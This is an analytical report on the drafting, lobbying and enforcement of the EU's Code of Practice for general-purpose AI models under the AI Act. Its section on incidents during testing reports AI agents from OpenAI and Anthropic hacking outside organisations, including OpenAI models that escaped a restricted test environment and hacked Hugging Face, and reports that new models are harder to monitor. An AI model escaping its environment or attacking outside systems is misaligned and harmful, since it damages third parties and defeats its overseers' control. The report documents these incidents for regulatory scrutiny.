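AI companies wanted more freedom in how they comply, and some complained that the Code as a whole went beyond the Act, as Marcelin and Apraxine report. On copyright, the think tank Bruegel (2025) similarly thought the third draft still restricted access to training data unnecessarily, though it accepted that models should not reproduce protected works or learn from pirated ones.

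COMMUNIA argued that the Chairs had no legal basis for the second draft's measures on model outputs, because Article 53(1)(c) concerns only what goes into a model. It also warned that a rule against similar outputs could catch lawful ones, such as parodies or imitations of a style. The warning is sensible, but the legal argument is doubtful, because the Act requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law in general and mentions opt-outs only "in particular". A chatbot that reproduces most of a novel can infringe copyright too.

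However, COMMUNIA did not simply side with the companies. Its *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025) found that the Chairs had toned down the chapter's ambitions "quite a bit" in the third draft.

### What the final chapter gave them

The final chapter, as the European Commission published it, meets some of the demands and ignores others.

| Demand | Third draft | Final Code |
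|---|---|---|
| Keep pirate sites out of training data | "Reasonable efforts" to avoid officially recognised sites | Firm promise to exclude officially recognised sites |
| Publish the copyright policy | Summary encouraged | The same |
| Respect opt-outs other than robots.txt | "Best efforts", for protocols that meet certain conditions | Firm promise, under similar conditions |
| Disclose crawlers | Reasonable measures, with publication as one option | Compulsory publication, with automatic notice of changes |
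| Check datasets from other parties | Reasonable efforts to ask about robots.txt | No measure |
| Deal with complaints | A way to submit them | Diligent action within a reasonable time |
| Protect visibility in search | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Stop models from reproducing works | "Reasonable efforts" against repeated infringement | "Appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards |
| Keep records of each work | No requirement | No requirement |

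The word "dilution" fits the change from the third draft to the final text only on datasets. This matters because the rule on pirate sites covers only web crawling. If a company downloads a ready-made collection of pirated books, no measure in the chapter requires it to check where the books came from. The Chairs merely noted that copyright law still applies to content that others have scraped.

The Chairs did respond to the fear that companies would use the Code as a defence in court. The final version of the copyright chapter states that following the Code "does not constitute compliance" with EU copyright law, and leaves the courts to interpret that law. Signatories also acknowledge that copyright is based on prior consent unless an exception applies.

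None of this satisfied the coalition. IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), issued on 30 July by 40 organisations, nearly the same ones as in March, calls the Code, the Commission's guidelines and the template a "missed opportunity" and a "betrayal" of the Act's objectives. It also says that the Commission largely ignored their feedback. That claim is too harsh on pirate sites, crawlers and complaints, where the text had changed in their favour. It is fairer on robots.txt and on their central demand, to know which works companies had used.

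### The search for other opt-outs

Under the final Code, a signatory must respect a machine-readable opt-out protocol other than robots.txt if a European or international standards body has adopted it. If none has, the signatory must respect the protocol only if it is technically workable, widely used by rights holders and "generally agreed" in EU-level discussions that include AI companies. The value of this firmer commitment therefore depends on whether standards bodies or the participants in those discussions can agree on a protocol.

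In December 2025 the Commission opened a consultation to draw up a list of accepted machine-readable opt-out protocols (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission opened consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols*). It planned to review the list at least every two years (SCL, *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*). The consultation covered seven protocols and revealed strong disagreement (CEPIC, *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*). Rights holders themselves have never agreed on a single replacement for robots.txt.

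A first workshop in June 2026 also ended in disagreement, and the Commission postponed the second. *Copyright & AI* (2026), an article on a technology industry blog, argues that none of the seven protocols is fit for purpose. Metadata attached to a photo or song, for example, often gets lost when people copy the file. This is a real difficulty, but it leaves an illustrator whose pictures are on other people's websites without an opt-out that signatories have promised to respect. In October 2026, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) still found no agreed standard and proposed an EU register of opt-outs.

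The larger legal question, whether companies can rely on the mining exception to train AI, is also open. In a case between a Hungarian publisher and Google, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the EU's Court of Justice in November to reject the questions about AI training as hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. If the Court follows this advice, authors will have to wait for another case for an answer.

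## Who had access to the drafters

Several groups that disliked the Code's content also disliked how the AI Office ran the drafting. They argued that large AI companies had more access to the Chairs than anyone else, and the evidence for this is good. It is harder to show that this access changed the text, because the Chairs refused some of the companies' most important requests and had other reasons for several of the changes that companies wanted.

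### Workshops for model providers

The most detailed account is *Coded for Privileged Access*, by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner LobbyControl. It draws on interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous, and on confidential lobbying papers. The two groups found that the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations as participants, but only model providers could attend separate workshops with the Chairs. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of those invited. A few European developers, such as Mistral AI, were also invited.

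The other 350 or so organisations had only plenaries and working group meetings. They submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online tool, and voted on them. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular, though according to the groups' sources it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19, which defends freedom of expression, said they could respond to speakers only with emojis. The deadline to apply for a speaking slot sometimes passed before participants had seen the document they wanted to discuss.

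Model providers were a small minority of participants, so voting on questions should have helped everyone else. But the others could use their majority only if they could find their allies. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards. Many civil society organisations also relied on one or two people to follow the whole process, which made short deadlines much harder for them than for a company with a large policy team.

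In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Other stakeholders did outnumber developers, but a closed workshop with the drafters is far more valuable than a few minutes in a meeting with hundreds of others.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had used "the same channels", according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. His claim is hard to reconcile with the provider workshops, which were an official part of the process. The Commission could have defended the workshops better by pointing to Article 56 of the Act, which gives providers a larger role in drafting than civil society. Companies also know best whether they can carry out a measure.

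Even some critics accepted this arrangement. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain said it could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) called the workshops "understandable" because companies would have to implement the Code, but noted that civil society had not received the same treatment.

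Civil society had one workshop of its own, on 24 March 2025, after the third draft came out. Van der Geest said participants learned there that only minor changes were still possible, although the Chairs later rewrote the rules for identifying risks. The AI Office had promised to share the minutes of the provider workshops but did not, according to the groups' sources. These failings are more serious than the provider workshops themselves. With the minutes, other participants could at least have answered the companies' arguments.

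### The consultants and the Ombudsman

The AI Office paid three outside organisations to support the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Corporate Europe Observatory found that all three had ties to model providers:

- Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot. It gave Wavestone a partner award at the end of 2024, when the consultancy was already working for the AI Office.
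- Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, bought Intellera in April 2024.
- CEPS had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Members pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and can comment on its research priorities.

EU financial rules require the Commission to reject a contractor if a conflicting interest could compromise its independence. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told the two groups that commercial ties do not automatically amount to such a conflict and that the Commission has wide discretion. He considered the arrangement legal but possibly problematic for democracy. He wanted to know whether the consultants had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked them.

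Insiders said the consultants mostly organised meetings, handled communications and collected questions. They also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. This task matters most because a summary could determine which arguments the Chairs noticed, but the groups gave no example of a slanted summary. Wavestone would not say what it had done for the AI Office, citing its customers' privacy.

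In June 2025 the two groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported their claim that the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported their argument that the Commission should have rejected Wavestone and Intellera because both firms had a direct commercial interest in the rules.

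They could point to the Ombudsman's 2020 warning about hiring firms with an interest in the policy they advise on. This was probably the case covered in Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*, which concerned a contract with the asset manager BlackRock for a study on banking supervision. A later case helps them more. The European Ombudsman (2023) looked into a contract for a study of merger policy, which the Commission had given to a consultancy specialising in competition law. The Commission ended that contract during the inquiry because people might have seen the results as biased, and did not require proof that they were.

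The complaint about the Code does not appear to have led to a published decision. In The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho listed three ongoing inquiries into AI, none of them about the consultants. One concerned possible gaps between the Code and the Act, including on reporting energy consumption. Anjinho closed an inquiry on that subject in October 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

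Corporate Europe Observatory made more progress with a separate complaint about harmonised standards for AI. According to the European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025*, the complaint was that the standards bodies do not have to disclose who works on the standards and do not publish minutes of their meetings. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) followed in November. A harmonised standard may eventually replace the Code, whose Chairs are publicly known, but the public might not learn who wrote the standard.

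### Leaving or staying

The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the drafting on 2 April 2025. It cited "the absence of safeguards for the right to information" and the industry's "overwhelming influence", according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations*. It was particularly worried about deepfakes and mass disinformation, and the third draft had just weakened the provisions on risks to democracy.

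As early as February, some participants had talked of walking out, but most stayed. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that by staying they let officials "rubber stamp" the result, but that if they left, the minimum requirements might fall further. Another said the Code would be "a joke" if the companies did not sign it, so the drafters had to give them enough to get their signatures.

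A threat to leave therefore gave a company much more leverage than it gave a rights group. If the largest developers had left, the safety chapter would have applied to hardly anyone. When Reporters Without Borders left, the Chairs lost an expert critic and some legitimacy, but they could still finish the Code. Nobody can say whether the group's exit helped bring democratic processes back into the main text in July, or whether the groups that stayed achieved this. WITNESS later called the final Code "robust", but still wanted equal participation in other EU processes.

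### The last months of drafting

On 30 June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati made the more serious accusation that the Commission had given a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. In earlier rounds, civil society groups could at least comment on the same drafts as the companies, but if the accusation is true, they could not comment on this one.

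Nemitz and Oueslati did not say which companies had received the text or when. Oueslati also worked for The Future Society, which had signed civil society's protest in March. But other accounts support theirs. Members of the European Parliament complained in July that most providers had reportedly seen the full text first. Caroli and Uuk wrote that the Chairs and the AI Office had spent two months trying to accommodate industry's concerns "as much as possible". All these accounts come from critics of the companies and may share sources, so late privileged access is likely but not proven.

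Nemitz and Oueslati also warned the Commission not to take every complaint at face value, because companies often call a rule unworkable and then comply with it. Google, for example, first said it could not handle requests to remove personal information from search results, and now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. Such cases are a good reason to ask companies for evidence, but they do not show that any particular objection to the Code was false.

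### What companies and governments wanted

Early in 2025, in a confidential paper that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. Its top lobbyist said Meta would not sign without significant changes. Google also cast doubt on whether it would take part. At the Paris summit in February, a week after the two companies' public criticism, Commission Vice-President Virkkunen promised the Code would not create "any extra burden".

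Google and Microsoft sent papers to the member states arguing that the Code went beyond the Act and would hold back innovation. On copyright, they objected to having to prove their compliance. Normally an author who sues must prove that a company copied her work, although only the company knows what is in its training data. Google and Microsoft did not want the Code to reverse this burden of proof. Pfister Fetz complained that authors had never been asked for permission and now had to prove that companies had used their books.

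Caroli and Uuk note that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, acknowledged at the Paris summit that the Code largely matched industry best practice.

The American government went further than the companies. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that European regulation could kill AI, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes and fines on American technology companies. In late April, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission, calling the Code excessively burdensome and pressing for a pause in implementing the AI Act. The Commission confirmed receiving the letter.

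In April 2025, fifteen European business associations, including Germany's Bitkom and France's Numeum, set out their own objections in *A Code of Practice that works for Europe*. They called the third draft "encouraging" but insufficient, and complained that its heavy reporting obligations contradicted the Commission's plans to simplify regulation. They feared that Europe would fall further behind in AI.

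The associations also wanted more legal certainty for companies that modify existing models. For example, a small firm that retrains a model on medical texts needs to know whether it has become a provider with its own duties. The demand was reasonable, but it was mainly a matter for the Commission's separate guidelines. The letter does not name any measure that the Chairs should delete, so its influence on the Code is hard to trace.

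### The letters for and against a delay

By the summer, some businesses wanted to postpone the law itself. On 30 June, 33 start-up founders and investors complained that the Code was "incomplete" and companies could not comply with rules that did not yet exist in workable form. On 3 July, the heads of large European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on important parts of the AI Act. Caroli and Uuk count 46 chief executives. Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) puts the number of business leaders at 50 and names Airbus, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and Philips among their companies.

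The executives blamed "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations". They wanted to postpone the duties for general-purpose models, due in August 2025, and those for high-risk systems, due a year later. The delay would be used to simplify the rules. The Polish government had also proposed to the other member states that the EU consider a delay. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, stressed that the executives did not question the need for regulation and were asking for legal certainty.

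The letter's signatories were right that the Code was late, but the two months it was overdue when they wrote justify a delay of a few months much better than one of two years. Caroli and Uuk added that companies had known the duties and their starting date since mid-2024, and that a delay would penalise those that had prepared. They also noted that Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, had signed the letter three months after saying that regulation was not Europe's problem.

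Many of the companies that signed probably had more to gain from a delay to the high-risk rules. A bank or carmaker that builds on another company's model benefits from the provider's duty to give it technical information. A two-year pause would have postponed that duty too.

Civil society replied on 9 July with the letter from 5Rights Foundation, 42 other organisations and nine individuals, mostly academics. The signatories opposed delaying the Act or reopening its text, and saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary. They warned that "targeted changes" tend to grow, citing the Commission's first simplification package, which had weakened corporate sustainability rules. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared that package, which supports the signatories' worry about rushed procedures.

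The signatories also blamed industry mainly for the late technical standards that companies were now citing as a reason for delay, but they gave no evidence for this in their letter. They asked the Commission to set up the Advisory Forum, which the Act provides for to give civil society a formal role in its implementation.

The Commission did not pause the duties for general-purpose models, which began on 2 August 2025. But the AI Office's leniency towards signatories in the first year, and the later start of fines, gave companies part of the extra time they wanted.

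### How much lobbying explains

Several changes to the Code match what companies asked for, but most of them also have another possible explanation.

| Change | Companies' position | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination leaves the compulsory list (third draft) | Google and Microsoft asked for this | The Act ties systemic risk to advanced capabilities |
| Weaker checks on datasets from others (third draft) | Google and Microsoft opposed the stricter rule | The Chairs were shortening and merging the copyright measures |
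| Outside testing only in some cases (second draft) | Providers feared a pre-approval regime | The Act allows internal testing |
| Publication only where necessary (third draft) | Providers had called publication too burdensome | The Act directs most safety documents to the AI Office |
| No separate whistleblower commitment (final text) | No known request | An EU directive already protects whistleblowers |

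The case that companies influenced the code is strongest on discrimination. Corporate Europe Observatory shows that Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to make "large-scale, illegal discrimination" an optional risk. They got most of what they wanted in the third draft. The shared wording suggests that the two companies coordinated or worked from a common text, but it does not show that the Chairs acted on their request. Corporate Europe Observatory also weakens its account slightly by writing that the second draft introduced the division between compulsory and other risks, when the first draft already had it.

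The Chairs' legal argument was serious, and they repeated it after the Code was finished. But the Act's definition of systemic risk did not change between December 2024 and March 2025, and the Chairs had put discrimination on the compulsory list in two drafts under that same definition. The law alone therefore cannot explain why they changed their minds when they did. In those months, they had received another round of comments, Meta and Google had threatened not to sign, and Virkkunen had promised no extra burden. Companies probably did influence the decision, perhaps by supplying a legal argument that the Chairs found convincing.

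In other cases, such as the second draft's limits on outside testing, the Chairs said they were responding to companies. But not every concession was to industry alone, since COMMUNIA had also objected to some of the first draft's copyright duties.

The effect of American pressure is harder to trace. The US Mission's letter cannot have caused the changes in the third draft, which came out about six weeks before it, but Vance's speech and the tariff threats could have. After the letter, the Chairs made the text stricter in several places, including the rules on outside testing and crawlers, so even privileged access did not get companies everything they wanted.

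But the final text was also weaker than the third draft on third-party datasets, unacceptable risk tiers and publication. These changes came in the months when, according to Nemitz and Oueslati, a few companies had exclusive access. The Google, Microsoft and Meta papers that Corporate Europe Observatory describes mainly concern the second draft, so they cannot show who asked for the last changes. Records of the bilateral meetings would be much better evidence.

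## Signatures, enforcement and the disputed risks since August 2025

Most of the large Western AI developers signed the Code, including some that had threatened not to. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026, but by early December it had mostly asked companies questions. When sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok spread on the social network X around the start of 2026, the Commission investigated under a different law. The EU has since banned AI systems that produce such images, but has also postponed the rules the Chairs relied on when they removed discrimination from the compulsory list.

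### Who signed, and what the concessions bought

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The Commission's first list, in August 2025, included no large Chinese developer.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta had made much the same complaint about the second draft, and the Chairs' later concessions did not change its mind. xAI said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and the copyright rules went too far. It did not sign those parts, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on documentation and copyright.

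Google is the company most likely to have signed because of concessions. It had expressed doubt about taking part, then signed after getting most of what it wanted on discrimination. But the text it signed still required outside testing by default and could give testers much deeper access than providers had wanted.

Companies also had reasons to sign that were unrelated to the list of risks, such as the lenient first year and possibly lower fines. For a company with €100 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is €3 billion. Some signatories would probably have signed a stricter Code to get these benefits, but nobody can say which.

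Meta may have gained from the concessions even without signing the Code. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so this view is well informed but not official. If it is right, the Office also uses the Code to assess companies that refused to sign it, so a weaker text lowers the standard for them too.

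### Enforcement dates and the 2026 amendments

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could only engage informally with providers for the first year after their duties began in August 2025. The Office has been able to compel them since 2 August 2026.

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) lists the AI Office's new powers. The Office can demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to correct a problem or reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

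Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline matters less than it seems, because developers replace their main models so often that few people may still be using the old ones by then.

The amending regulation of July 2026, often called the AI Omnibus, did not change these dates. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

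| Date | What begins to apply | Effect of the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models | None |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to investigate and fine those providers | None |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images (NCII) or child sexual abuse material (CSAM) | New |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models released before August 2025 | None |
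| 2 December 2027 | Rules for most high-risk systems | Postponed from August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products | Postponed from August 2027 |

The amendments also centralised enforcement for general-purpose AI in the AI Office, as McCann FitzGerald's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* (2026) notes. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says that the Office enforces the Act's bans and transparency rules for any AI system whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. If a developer sells a chatbot based on its own model, the Office now supervises both the chatbot and the model.

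### The AI Office's first requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that requests on safety, security and copyright went to more than 30 companies, but dates them to 1 September. Mätzler's date of 24 August is more reliable for the first letters, because Mätzler works with companies that the Office supervises.

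The Office had said beforehand that it would rely mainly on persuasion. In answers to common questions, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, it called technical compliance dialogues its primary tool and expected them to intensify after August. A Commission official likewise told Soares that the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Talking to a cooperative company can solve a problem much faster than a formal case, which may take years. But outsiders cannot see what the Office asked for or accepted, so they cannot easily tell whether a dialogue succeeded or the regulator gave in.

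#### Incidents during testing

Two companies have received closer attention. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises the Commission's follow-up questions in November. It wanted to know

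- how many incidents there had been;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices.

It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

It is unclear whether the Commission could fine either company. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July had escaped from a restricted test environment. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but an escape from a test environment does not obviously count as such testing. The exemption also would not protect a company if the model was already on the market.

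The Code covers more of a model's development than this exemption suggests, because a signatory may continue developing a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. But since the Code adds no obligations to the Act, a company that broke a commitment in the Code during a test could argue that it had not broken the law. If that argument succeeded, compliance with the Code's rules on development would depend largely on companies' goodwill.

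### Calls for full enforcement

Shortly before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society organisations urged Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen to use them "with confidence and resolve". Soares reported the appeal on 30 July 2026 and named SaferAI as one of the organisations behind it. The appeal is almost certainly the letter CERNAI describes, which Bengio, Russell and several members of the European Parliament signed.

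In July, the signatories argued that the rules would lose credibility if the Commission never imposed penalties where they were appropriate. The Commission had just announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, and President Trump had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences.

Bengio had a particular reason to sign because he was one of the Chairs who wrote the Code. It lets each company decide which risks are acceptable, which works only if the AI Office challenges bad decisions.

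Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, expected the first three to six months of enforcement to shape later enforcement for years. Because the Office has few staff, Touzet wanted it to concentrate on the handful of companies with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident. The Office could start with cyber risks, but Touzet warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because they had not yet produced a visible warning. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, described Europe's response to the Hugging Face hack as "silence".

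The Commission does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. It sent requests for information within a month, so it started early, but critics soon wanted more. Uuk reported in October that Axel Voss, who had signed both lawmakers' letters about the Code, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Voss belongs to the same German party as von der Leyen, so his criticism was harder to dismiss as opposition politics.

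In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent another letter, to the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet. Russell signed it too, along with the MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper. The signatories asked that the Commission follow up its information requests with evaluations of models and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market, which suggests that the Commission had not yet taken these steps.

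The same letter says that the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves, and it asks the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. This is probably its most useful demand. For example, a company reports how much computing power it used to train a model, and that figure helps determine whether the safety duties apply. A regulator that cannot verify the figure has to trust the company.

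None of these demands specifically concerns discrimination or privacy. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, also expected the Office to begin with safety and security. Even if the Commission met all the scientists' demands, it might not address the risks that the rights groups had fought over until later.

### Rights risks in companies' frameworks

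The Commission's description of the law is closer to the rights groups' position than the Code is. Its August 2026 news announcement listed "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four risks that every signatory of the safety chapter must assess. The announcement is not binding, but it would make it awkward for the AI Office to argue later that such threats fall outside the definition of systemic risk.

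OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also covers harmful manipulation and models that might resist human control. Neither sets thresholds for discrimination, privacy violations, child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate imagery.

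Cohere is an exception, as its framework of February 2025 gives child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination as examples of the harms it tries to prevent. It may well be the unnamed company that the rights groups credited in March 2025 with taking such risks seriously. Yet Cohere scored lowest in the study by Stelling and colleagues, so a high score in that study is not evidence that a company pays attention to rights.

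These documents fit the groups' prediction that companies would concentrate on the compulsory risks, but they do not prove it. Companies revise their frameworks often, and most deal with child abuse images under separate usage policies. The Code also allows a company to consider NCII as a systemic risk, decide that it is not specific to advanced capabilities, and explain this to the AI Office in a confidential report, so a company may have done this without the public knowing.

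### The Grok images

In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into X over Grok under the Digital Services Act (DSA), Help Net Security reports. Doctored sexual pictures had spread on X, along with content that may have been CSAM.

The AI Act would have been little use at the time because the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's rules on models. The DSA was also easier to apply because X, as a very large platform, already had to assess such risks, whether or not they were specific to advanced AI capabilities.

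xAI had signed the safety chapter, which names CSAM and NCII as examples, and the images appeared anyway. But this does not show that a compulsory entry in the Code would have prevented them, because nobody could enforce the Code yet and xAI has not disclosed how it classified the risk.

The case gives both sides some support. The rights groups had argued in March 2025 that these harms belonged on the main list, and within a year one of them had led to a formal EU investigation. The Chairs had said that other EU laws would deal with such risks better, and one of those laws, the DSA, did apply. But it applied because Grok was part of X. If the same images had come from a small app running on someone else's model, the DSA's duties to assess risk would not have covered it.

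Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface notes, in an analysis that Uuk summarises, that the DSA does not regulate how companies build or train models and does not directly bind AI developers. If a model can produce abuse images because of its training data, only its developer can fix that, and X's duties as a platform do not cover such a fix.

### The ban on intimate images and child abuse material

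The AI Omnibus dealt with these harms more directly by adding two prohibitions to the Act, both of which have applied since 2 December 2026. The first covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The second covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

Under the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, a company may not offer such a system in either of two cases:

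- Producing the material is the system's intended purpose, as with a "nudification" app.
- The system's design makes this outcome reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, without significant technical modification, and the company has not installed adequate safeguards.

Using a system to make the material on purpose is also illegal, even if the system itself is lawful.

The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) suggest safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. These safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the likelihood of misuse. The recitals that explain the ban cite the widespread use of systems that generate such images, but do not mention Grok.

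Unlike the Code, the ban does not let a company disregard non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) on the grounds that small image generators pose the same problem. The company needs adequate safeguards if users of its app can easily make a stranger in a photograph appear naked, however advanced the model is.

The rights groups had asked the Chairs only to have providers assess these risks, so on CSAM and NCII the legislators gave them more than they had requested. But the ban applies to AI systems, not models. If a developer offers only a bare model, the start-up that turns it into an app must make it safe. The groups had complained about this burden on smaller companies.

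### Discrimination after the postponement

Amnesty International's *EU* (2026), a joint statement with groups including ARTICLE 19 and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, called on lawmakers to reject the Omnibus altogether. Those two groups had also signed the March 2025 letter about the Code. The statement said the final deal weakened the Act and encouraged industry lobbying. That criticism is hard to reconcile with the new bans, but it fairly describes what happened on discrimination.

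Among the other laws the Chairs relied on, the AI Act's own rules on high-risk systems are the most relevant to discrimination. The legislators have postponed those rules by 16 months and fundamental rights impact assessments until December 2027. The Commission is still collecting comments on a template for the assessments.

Suppose an advanced model marks down applicants with foreign names, and a small firm builds a recruitment tool on it. The model's provider can argue that the bias is not specific to high-impact capabilities and leave it out of its risk assessment. Until December 2027, the small firm has no duty under the high-risk rules to check for the bias either. Laws against employment discrimination still apply, but they mostly help people who already suspect discrimination.

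The amendments removed one obstacle to testing models for discrimination. Testing whether a model treats ethnic groups differently may require data on people's ethnicity, which EU law generally protects. Model providers may now use such data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and they apply the required safeguards. But the new article explicitly does not require them to do so. As under the Code, providers can look for discrimination but can often avoid doing so.

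### Elections, privacy and the DSA

The DSA now covers more of the other disputed risks than it did in 2025, because the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. CDT's objection that the law did not reach model providers without a large platform therefore no longer holds for OpenAI. Böswald considers the DSA the main framework for the risks that ChatGPT's design and use pose to fundamental rights, elections and minors, but thinks the AI Act is still necessary for duties concerning the model itself. Böswald also wants the Commission's DSA team and the AI Office to connect their risk assessments, since a problem in a product may originate in the model.

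Since August 2026, labelling rules have also required companies and others who publish deepfakes professionally to disclose that AI made them, with looser rules for obvious art and satire. This answers part of the concern about disinformation, but Böswald told Soares that AI can persuade people even when they know they are talking to a chatbot. Joe McNamee of EU DisinfoLab similarly argued that a fake image can work as propaganda after viewers learn that it is fake. If they are right, labels cannot replace testing how manipulative a model is before release, which the Code requires.

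The Advisory Forum that civil society asked for in July 2025 now exists, with members from both companies and non-commercial organisations. At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, the Forum elected Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT, one of the sharpest critics of the third draft, as a co-chair for two years. Members discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for their first advice.
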